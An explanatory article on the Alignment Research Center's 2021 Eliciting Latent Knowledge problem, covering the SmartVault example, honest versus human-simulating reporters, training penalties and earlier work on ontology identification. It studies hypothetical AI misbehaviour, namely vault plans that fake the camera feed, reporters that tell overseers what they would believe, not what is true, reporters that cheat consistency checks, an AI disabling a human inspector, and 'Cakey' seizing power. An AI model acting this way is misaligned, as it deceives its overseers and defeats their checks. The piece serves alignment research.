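# The Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem as first stated by the Alignment Research Center in December 2021

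## What happens in the SmartVault, and what is the problem?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train a model to answer truthfully about things it knows but its overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave the first detailed statement of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit research group, published the report in December 2021. In a later call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC described the goal as getting models to honestly answer "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

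Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI before ARC. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as ARC's head and a recent addition to OpenAI's board. Mark Xu was his colleague at ARC. According to the report's first footnote, Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and collaborated extensively on the writing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Cotra now works on loss-of-control risks at the AI evaluation group METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

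### Four ideas the problem rests on

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train one, developers run it on examples and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, not on how it computes them. Two networks can therefore reach the same loss through different internal computations and give different outputs on inputs that training didn't cover.

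Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, its internal variables. The knowledge is latent in the sense that developers can print all of these numbers but don't know which of them, if any, represent "the diamond has gone".

A Bayes net is a tidier object. It consists of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each value of a variable given the values of the variables that point to it. A toy net for a guarded room might have three variables: whether the diamond is there, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and what the video shows. If the first two are independent, the whole net amounts to

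P(diamond, tampering, video) = P(diamond) × P(tampering) × P(video | diamond, tampering).

Inference means fixing the observed variables, here the video, and computing the probabilities of the rest. This can be very hard in a large net because it requires finding the best of all possible explanations for the observation.

The fourth idea is an ontology, the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. People think about a vault in terms of diamonds, doors and thieves, but a trained model might represent it as particles at positions, or in some way that has no short description. In its announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

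### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators that can work together to stop even sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so builds an AI system to do it.

The system's main part is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the forecast video and judge whether things turned out well. The developers collect these judgements and train another model to predict them. The system then searches through action sequences and executes the one whose forecast video would get the best rating. For simplicity, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lets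 the reader imagine a brute-force search and a vault that chooses all its actions at once.

The search picks the actions a that maximise R(V(a)), where V(a) is the forecast video after those actions and R is the predicted human rating. The diamond's location affects this score only through what the video shows.

Some of the action sequences that produce a good-looking video keep thieves out, but others swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simple case in which a robber puts a screen in front of the lens, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up between two frames, a person watching the video can't see the change. The search can select a plan like this without any intent to deceive, if it is thorough enough to consider one whose video rates higher than the video of honest guarding.

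Christiano and colleagues think it is a sensible precaution to install more cameras, have them watch one another, and tell the human raters to pay closer attention, but they give two reasons for not relying on this. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough. Even if it keeps working, that is "at best an empirical contingency", and they want a training strategy that works in the worst case. They also dislike the situation it creates, in which the owner keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending a person to look inside has the same problem, because a human inspector is one more sensor. In the worst case the system, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

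One could also refuse to build systems that choose plans we can't understand based on their predicted results. ARC worries that if building such systems turns out to be a very effective way to get powerful AI, competition will give somebody strong incentives to do it despite the risk. The report does little to show that the approach will be that effective. But a reader who doubts this can still accept the technical problem, since it arises for anyone who does build such a system.

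### Why say that the predictor "knows"?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that the predictor "knows" about tampering, and keeps the word in quotation marks. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a long and complicated sequence of actions, but the camera shows one only because those actions hacked it. The predictor could not have forecast the image correctly without some representation of the hack. In the Bayes net version, if the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because of tampering, the tampering must show up somewhere in the probabilities it computes for its other variables.

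The argument applies only to a predictor that forecasts a diamond because of the hack, and that would have forecast an empty pedestal if the same robbery had gone ahead without it. A crude predictor that always forecast a diamond, because the camera has usually shown one, would also be right about the hacked feed but would know nothing of the hack. The developers are trying to get the first kind, since the search relies on the predictor to tell good plans from bad ones over a huge range of actions.

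The missing facts are also easy to state. People understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room in front of it, and the question is about the room, so nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying" to do. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get a true answer, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the trick worked.

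### The reporter and the obvious way to train it

To get such answers, ARC adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. ARC pictures the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into a video, though it grants that a real model might not divide so neatly. The reporter draws on the first stage to answer questions in ordinary language.

An appendix makes this concrete with a variational autoencoder, a type of model that compresses its representation of a situation into a list of numbers, z. One component predicts z from the earlier video and the actions. A second infers z from these and the later video, and a third turns z back into video. Training penalises differences between the two versions of z and errors in reproducing the camera's video. The reporter receives a question and a z inferred by the second component, and a human judge assigns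 a loss to its answer, with zero for a good answer.

The baseline strategy trains the reporter on easy questions, because people would often mislabel the hard ones, where a clever plan has left them unsure what happened. The developers let a weak AI operate the vault, and people can follow its plans from start to finish. It may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that any rater would spot. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over.

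There is some reason for this hope. The predictor already understands the scene, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls it plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer questions is to put that understanding into words.

### Two reporters with the same marks

To show how the strategy could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a possible world in which the predictor reasons with one Bayes net and the human raters with another. The predictor fixes its variables for the earlier video and the actions, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the later video. The raters see both videos and the actions, infer the other variables in their own net, and use the relevant ones to answer each question.

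ARC acknowledges that no real network or person is this orderly. It uses the case anyway because the case is possible, and a strategy meant to work however the predictor thinks must work in every possible case. This is part of ARC's builder and breaker method, in which one side proposes a strategy and the other looks for a case that defeats it. ARC also judges, without offering proof, that a messier predictor would probably make honest reporting harder to train, if it made any difference.

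The intended reporter is the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has worked out into the human's variables. For example, the human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and sets the human variable accordingly. If the coordinates are inside a thief's bag, it answers "inside a robber's pack", even if the video looks peaceful.

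This case is easy because both nets divide up the same space, one more finely than the other. For the general case, ARC admits in a footnote that it cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why we should expect them to exist.

The worry in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is that the reporter will be a human simulator. A human simulator uses only the earlier video, the actions and the predicted later video, and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them. It ignores everything else the predictor computed, including the diamond's coordinates in the thief's bag.

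Two plans illustrate the problem, using probabilities invented for this report. Under Plan A, which guards the diamond, the video looks good with probability 0.90 and the diamond is really there with probability 0.90. Under Plan B, which fakes the camera feed, the video looks good with probability 0.99 and the diamond is there with probability 0.03. The example assumes that the predictor has these probabilities right, and that the owner, who cannot follow either plan's actions, believes the diamond is safe exactly when the video looks good.

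| How the search scores a plan | Plan A | Plan B | Plan it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the video looks good | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |
| Human simulator's probability that the diamond is there | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |
| Direct translator's probability that the diamond is there | 0.90 | 0.03 | A |

Asking a human simulator doesn't help the owner. Its answer depends only on the same video and on actions the owner can't interpret, so it reproduces the original score. The search picks Plan B because it scores 0.09 higher on looking good, even though the chance of keeping the diamond falls from 0.90 to 0.03. The search would still return Plan B if it were the only such plan among a thousand honest plans scoring 0.90.

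Suppose both reporters go through the baseline training on 1,000 easy cases, all correctly labelled. A person can tell what happened in every case, so what a person would believe matches what is true. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore both get all 1,000 right. Their losses are equal and would stay equal with more cases of the same sort. They differ only on plans like B, for which nobody has trustworthy labels.

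Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the human simulator, and that this uncertainty is reason enough to distrust the strategy. In a retelling for a general audience, the blog Astral Codex Ten has the AI decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". The coin flip is a slightly optimistic comparison. Learning procedures have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on one sort of function when several fit the data equally well, and nothing said so far rules out a bias that favours the human simulator every time.

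### What labelling mistakes do

So far the labels have been perfect, and the two reporters have tied. Suppose instead that in 10 of the 1,000 cases the raters missed something and wrote "the diamond is there" when it was not. The direct translator gives the true answer in those cases, so it disagrees with 1 per cent of the labels. The human simulator is the wrong reporter, but it now scores higher, because it predicts what the raters would believe, mistakes included, and so matches all 1,000 labels.

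The mistakes have to be systematic for this to happen. If a rater meant "no" and pressed the wrong button, nothing in the video or the actions would predict the slip, and both reporters would be marked wrong. The dangerous errors follow from how people read the evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), which still uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator", makes a similar point about language models. Flawed feedback can make a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, an efficient way to reduce the loss.

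ARC suggests several ways to handle such errors. One is a more forgiving loss, which penalizes the reporter only when a person judges its answer unambiguously worse than an alternative. This removes the penalty for departing from arbitrary human choices of wording, but it would not help with the ten cases above, where the raters were confident and wrong. For those, ARC suggests training an AI critic to point out how the raters might be mistaken, so that they withhold judgement more often. It would also look for the few data points that most influence the reporter, and either relabel them more carefully or discard them.

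How clean the data must be depends on how much of it training needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If training needs a billion examples with no errors, the rate must be about one in a billion, which ARC thinks may be within reach for people who are careful and a bit paranoid. ARC is more hopeful about this than about inductive bias, and leaves labelling errors aside for most of the report. Correcting all ten labels in the example would only restore the tie, and the baseline strategy could still produce the human simulator.

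## What would count as a solution, and why did every method the authors tried fail?

### The formal statement

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any system trained by gradient descent, whether or not it reasons like a Bayes net. They begin with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would build if they ignored the problem. It consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss L(M), and an optimisation algorithm that chooses θ to make the loss small. In the SmartVault example, the benchmark is the predictor, and L measures its errors in forecasting video. The benchmark could also be an image classifier or an agent that collects rewards.

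A solution must supply a modified architecture, M⁺, and a way to train it that uses a similar amount of computation. M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M, except that it can also answer a question Q in natural language once it has produced everything else. After training it must meet three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
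3. When somebody asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

The limits on time, loss and training cost keep the truthful system competitive, so that nobody has a reason to build the benchmark instead.

An answer can meet the condition without being true. Suppose a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, so that the predictor assigns a 0.95 probability to the diamond being there when it is gone. The answer "Yes, it's there" is then false but allowed, because it matches the predictor's best estimate. In Plan B, where the camera feed is faked, the predictor assigns a probability of only 0.03 to the diamond being there, so the same answer violates the condition.

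### When does a model "know" something?

The authors admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge. They offer informal criteria for recognising clear cases instead. Suppose a model answers A on some input when A′ was the right answer. The case for saying that it knew better is strong if all of the following hold:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, call it Z. In the vault, Z might be whether the diamond is on the pedestal.
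- A and A′ are very different answers.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people can work out Z for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the model's own task, so that the best output would depend on Z.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model gets a lower loss because it does.
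- On this particular input, that same feature gives the model a significantly lower loss than its output would get if A were the right answer.

Under the criteria about tracking, a model counts as knowing about the diamond only if that knowledge improves its predictions. An internal variable that correlates with the diamond by chance would not be enough.

ARC says that these conditions are not necessary. They may not be sufficient either, because ARC allows that a model might meet all of them and still, intuitively, not know. The builder would then have to argue the point, and people would use their judgement to decide. ARC doesn't expect a formal definition until somebody has solved the problem.

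ARC needs the word "know" only to reject proposals, so the lack of a precise definition is a less serious gap than it would be for certifying a finished system. If the predictor has worked out that the diamond was stolen, and the human simulator still answers "yes" when asked whether it is there, we can call that a failure without a theory of knowledge. ARC would count it as significant progress if proposals failed only in cases where people could reasonably disagree about what the model knew.

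### The builder and the breaker

The builder starts a round by proposing a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, a possible way the predictor and the humans might think. The builder says what reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

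The breaker's counterexample counts only if the model understands the question and the answer is plainly wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair example of theft, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is borderline. ARC also sets aside a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because it thinks realistic regularisation would deal with this. The breaker may describe a case informally, but has to be able to make it precise if the builder asks.

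Within these limits, a single failing case is enough to reject a method, even if that case is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, especially if the method relies on AI being unable to outsmart people. The failure might come without clear warning and leave too little time to find a replacement. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on than the realistic one, because researchers can test a strategy against very simple imaginary cases and reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

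A strategy is rejected if it fails on even one imagined predictor, though it might work on every predictor that anybody actually builds. A list of failures also doesn't prove that the next idea must fail. The Alignment Research Center later gave prizes to proposals that it thought overcame every counterexample listed by then.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the main test case in the public comments. He wrote that the authors had explained why they pictured the predictor as a Bayes net, but not why this was a reasonable model of people. Cotra replied that she saw it as an extension of the worst-case assumption. She argued that beings who reason with Bayes nets are logically and physically possible, and that we wouldn't want alignment to fail for them.

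Ngo answered that a solution for Bayes nets may not cover humans, though a solution to the worst case would. If messier reasoners could be harder to deal with, then Bayes nets are not the worst case. Cotra replied that the game continues after a builder handles Bayes nets, because the breaker returns with something harder. Christiano added that the training strategies don't mention Bayes nets, so a builder can exploit things people do that a Bayes net doesn't capture, such as running experiments. Xu said that real people probably don't use Bayes nets. ARC chose them because they make it fairly clear what a good reporter should do, and he knew of no concrete model of human reasoning to which the arguments wouldn't extend.

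I find no gap in these replies as far as the failures go.

A strategy that fails for people who think in Bayes nets fails the worst-case test, regardless of how real people think. Success would show much less, because the strategy would have passed only one test. Ngo accepted the point about the game but remained a little wary of how much the argument relied on the human Bayes net.

### Three ways to get better data

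Under the baseline strategy, a reporter that answers honestly and one that predicts what a human would say do equally well in training, because people can see what happened in every training case. The natural remedy is to add cases where the labeler knows something a viewer would miss.

**A human operates the vault.** A trusted person could run the actuators, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. A viewer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is sound. A reporter that copies the viewer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

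The breaker responds with a reporter that uses the same concepts as the viewer but reasons better. It does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, in effect checking all hundred weaknesses, and so finds number 9. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters again do equally well. Their answers differ later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, because inference in the human net, however careful, can't find an explanation that the net doesn't contain.

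**AI helps people understand more.** If human concepts are too limited, AI assistants could help extend them. ARC uses "doing science" to mean the ways people improve their picture of the world, including reading and weighing arguments as well as running experiments. The assistants might be trained using debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling, proposals that all roughly involve breaking tasks into parts until a human can check the smallest ones. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants are honest.

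The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent and science are different processes, and either may need less computation to acquire a given piece of knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model could well take far more computation to train. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, a solution is allowed to add 10, and teaching people everything the predictor knows would take 1,000. Training would reach the limit while people still lacked most of that knowledge. A reporter that reasons with whatever people have learned by then will match all their labels but miss any tampering that depends on knowledge they still lack.

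This counterexample depends on the resource limit in the formal statement, because with unlimited computation the teaching could continue. The authors call it only superficially plausible that science would need so many more resources than gradient descent. A builder could rule out the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can with similar resources, but the authors knew of no argument that shows this.

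**People adopt the best-predicting model.** Imitative generalisation uses optimisation to choose what people should believe. It searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would lead people to make the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. A learned model predicts what people would forecast after each change. People then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. Ideally, they would learn how transistors behave and still know what a diamond is.

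In the worst case, the net that forecasts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Or the old names might remain but refer to different things, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have an excellent tool for predicting video but no way to use it to tell whether the diamond is safe.

This is an ontology mismatch. ARC thinks a neat mismatch, where people think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms, is unlikely. An AI might predict how a society behaves from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognise the model's internal variables as concepts of any kind. It notes that researchers can identify some of the computations inside large language models but can't identify many others.

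People might still be able to work out the correspondence by studying the net. ARC imagines aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe, along with the part that turns the simulation into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules ourselves, but only a few years to match its parts to everyday things, and the right match might be obvious once found. ARC does not rely on this, because nobody has described how to recognise the right match for an arbitrary net. It calls the task of finding the match ontology identification, and in 2021 it could not say whether this was 50 per cent or 5 per cent of what remained of ELK. The other main difficulty it saw was learned optimisation, where the trained model itself contains a process that learns or searches.

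### Five penalties

If no dataset separates the two reporters, training can take account of how they compute their answers. A regulariser adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels both reporters have the same question-answering loss, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

| Penalise | Why this should favour the direct translator | Case in which it fails |
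|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It stores only the links between human concepts and the predictor, not a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor is so large that the links are more complex than the human model |
| Computation time | It can reuse inference that the predictor has already done | The training questions need only easy inference in the human net |
| Use of late-computed variables | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | What people will believe becomes clear before what is true |
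| Working with many predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor | A bad reporter recognises the right predictor and talks nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistency across inputs | Its answers all come from the same picture of the world | A bad reporter learns to pass the consistency checks |

The complexity penalty fails because the direct translator may become more complex as the predictor grows, while the human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think and so stays fixed. The penalty helps only while the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator.

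Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their imaginary observers see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the pattern. A human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, whose complexity grows more slowly, so the direct translator is more complex than the simulator once the objects are large enough.

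A large predictor also makes direct translation slow, since even a simple question might involve many of, say, 10¹³ variables. But the direct translator has an advantage that may grow with the predictor, because it can reuse the predictor's inference while the human simulator has to do its own. The breaker therefore has to claim that the human simulator's inference is easy on the training questions. It can't be easy in general, because some inferences, such as working out what an encrypted message says without the key, are very hard. But both reporters may fail on an encrypted message, so this example may not distinguish them.

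The authors thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever dataset with problems for which direct translation is the most efficient way to get the answer. They would even accept a reporter that used direct translation somewhere inside it, since another method might then extract that part.

One method discourages the reporter from reading variables that the predictor computes late, by penalising it for its own computation and for all the predictor's work on the variables it reads. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip. A more careful robber might tamper with the camera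 perfectly and steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can therefore save computation by stopping when it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty favours this shortcut if it ever helps in training.

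One method penalises reporters that work with many predictors, because the direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. But a bad reporter can defeat the penalty by memorising a description of the right predictor, quickly checking for a match, and answering nonsense if the check fails. This is easy when the predictor is huge but simple to describe, like a few laws of physics applied to a vast number of atoms. The authors admitted that a good predictor must also know how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, including the arrangements that make up people, which is not simple to describe.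 They doubted that this would rescue the penalty but did not consider the question settled.

The most elaborate idea is to check for inconsistency. Suppose some innocent-looking feature of the actions, X, helps to corrupt the camera. Given X, the predictor puts tampering at 49 per cent and a successful defence of the diamond at 1 per cent, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who don't understand X put each at 1 per cent. When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator therefore divides the probability equally between the two explanations. Over many cases it reports tampering 25 per cent of the time and a successful defence 25 per cent of the time, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator's reports don't show this suspicious correlation, so training can penalise it.

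A bad reporter could learn to hide the correlation by starting with the human simulator's answers and adjusting them until the correlation disappeared. To know which way to adjust them, it must find out where human forecasts go wrong. It might not need to run the enormous predictor many times to do this, because a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, cheating this way still takes far less computation than direct translation.

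The authors called this argument "very far from watertight". If training picks the inputs at random, a bad reporter can't predict which other answers it has to agree with, and there are exponentially many possibilities. They compared this to a result in complexity theory, where a weak checker can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. They still suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth.

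In the comments, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had read a draft, suspected that penalising complexity, computation time and late-computed variables would probably make matters worse. He was less worried about the other two penalties. Christiano found this plausible for complexity and, to a lesser extent, for computation time. He disagreed about late-computed variables, because he couldn't easily see how translating the predictor's knowledge could come later than generating a video and then interpreting it.

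Christiano also argued that a harmful penalty might not do much damage in practice. ARC would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. A penalty that backfired would produce one useless reporter without affecting the others. This works only if at least one reporter reports the problem, and if nobody has trained the reporters to give alarming answers or to differ for the sake of it. Christiano didn't think ARC's method was well suited to determining which penalties were likely to help, and he would want early experiments to help answer that.

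## Where did the problem come from, and why did the authors call it central to alignment?

ARC named the problem, but other researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been describing parts of it for ten years. Christiano and colleagues write that readers who find ELK important should give MIRI's researchers significant credit.

### Goals that lose their meaning

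The earliest write-up ARC knew of is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). It concerns an agent that acquires a better model of the world after its goal has been defined in terms of the old one. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent must then translate its goal into the new model before it can tell which states are good.

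One option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. The SmartVault's owner has the same problem with the camera.

De Blanc's alternative is a mapping φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, φ gives a probability for each old state t, and the new state's utility is the weighted average

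U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

A search chooses φ and a mapping in the other direction so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the right answer. The two models should also predict similar sensory data.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right end, and then discovers that there are five squares. The agent sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten runs matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as intended. But if the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the same mapping would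 have given the new third square a utility of 0.496 and the new fourth square a utility of 1. The agent would have gone to the fourth square, although whoever wrote the goal had never considered which of the new squares it should prefer.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large models. It also requires two models whose states somebody can list, but in ELK one model is a trained network and the other is in people's heads. Christiano and colleagues think the method would fail on a counterexample like those that their own penalties failed on.

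Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) posed the related puzzle of how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because its physical definition seems precise. *Ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, then shows how hard it is to give an agent even this goal.

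The example starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could predict its sensory inputs. The program that predicts best presumably represents the outside world somehow, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that representation. Suppose the designers allow only programs that simulate classical atoms in a known format, so that the agent can count the carbon atoms. Because the real universe is quantum-mechanical, the simplest allowed program that accounts for a quantum experiment is one that simulates a giant computer, made of classical atoms, which runs a simulation of quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer and would be indifferent to ours.

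A person would instead conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. *Ontology identification* offers no formula for this step, which it says can involve a value judgement, such as deciding whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. It compares this decision to asking whether we should care about a chimpanzee as we do about a person.

Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and ask only for correct answers in cases as clear as camera tampering. They also study a network trained by gradient descent rather than an agent whose concepts change as it learns, though they call this mostly a difference in framing. More substantially, they are less confident that the network contains anything we would recognise as a model of the world.

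### Labels, sensors and things nobody observes

The human simulator also has a predecessor in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, last edited in 2016, where Yudkowsky imagines training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a webcam, and a second presses a button when they see a strawberry. The trainers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but the labels also fit "whatever makes this person think of a strawberry" and "whatever presses the button".

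Concepts closer to the button fit the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a model of the person and the floor explains the label, but facts about strawberries don't. Experiments make the problem worse, because an AI testing which concept is right can press the button itself and observe that this counts as a success. Yudkowsky adds that the problem may appear late, because an AI may be able to model strawberries long before it can model the person labelling them.

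Christiano and colleagues consider Yudkowsky's concern essentially the same as their own counterexample, but with a different emphasis. He worried mostly about errors in the labels, while they worried mostly that training might select the wrong reporter even when every label is right.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) how to give a system goals about its environment rather than its sensors. In their example, a system has to put food in a room, and learns from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. It could pass every check by using a printed picture of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight, and by tricking the person into pressing the button.

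Taylor and colleagues suggested compressing each state of the world S into a short list of features φ(S), and scoring states by how close their features are to those of a state G that certainly contains a sandwich. If the features have to help predict what the system would observe after various actions, the paper fake should score badly, because moving the camera would reveal it. This fails if the system plugs itself into a virtual reality that shows a sandwich from every angle. Taylor and colleagues therefore proposed that features should change only slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still look round and see no sandwich, so the features should be far from those of G. If they went from 5 units away to 0.1 units away in one step, they would have moved at least 4.9 units, which would break the rule. But 49 steps of 0.1 units cover the same distance, so the rule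 would also have to deal with gradual deception. ARC sympathised with the intuition but could not turn it into a promising approach to ELK.

John Wentworth's version is about people's values. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person would hate that world but ranks it no lower because they don't know about the genocide. The AI may then wrongly conclude that the person only minds genocides that reach the news.

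Wentworth argued that people value things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They want others to be happy, not just to believe that others are happy. But the concepts they use belong to a human picture of the world and may not match anything outside it. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example. An AI that adopts the human picture may predict badly, but if it uses a different one, the things people value may not be defined there. Wentworth called this "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". ARC regarded his question as essentially equivalent to ontology identification, so in calling ELK central it was partly endorsing his view.

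### How Christiano arrived at it

In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it. Most ways of avoiding this depend on what neural networks tend to learn and how they change as they grow. He thought it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment whatever those facts turned out to be, and ARC later applied this worst-case standard to ELK. A footnote in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares the structure of one of its algorithms to that in an earlier post, "Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers". That post's title already describes the choice between the two reporters.

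He came to ontology identification through a more alarming case, in which gradient descent produces a competent agent with its own goals. He hoped to train for the knowledge such an agent would have without creating the agent, by searching for the beliefs that would let people perform as well as it does. ELK was the obstacle, because if the best beliefs take the form of a model people can't interpret, people can't use that model to check whether a proposed action is dangerous.

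### The argument from Cakey

Alignment researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Inner alignment means making sure the trained AI actually pursues that objective, rather than just scoring well on it during training. Christiano and colleagues make their strongest claim about outer alignment, and explain it with a deliberately silly example.

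Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score them from 1 to 10. An AI called Cakey gets better and better at this until it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for ever. To get Cakey's abilities without the coup, ARC would follow four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
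2. Use ELK to interpret those instructions. The best ones may amount to "run this physics simulation", and people need to know whether anybody in the simulated future is alive.
3. Have people write a procedure for scoring predicted futures, which favours keeping humans safe, keeping options open and leaving the big decisions to future humans.
4. Train a reward model on the scores, and use it to train a new AI.

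The authors think the same steps could replace any reward based on consequences, not just the one in the cake example. They looked for hard cases in every step and judged that the second contained much of the difficulty. That judgement is the main support for calling ELK central, and it concerns a plan whose details they describe as rough. If the search in the first step proved impractical, even a perfect solution to ELK would not give them the reward they wanted.

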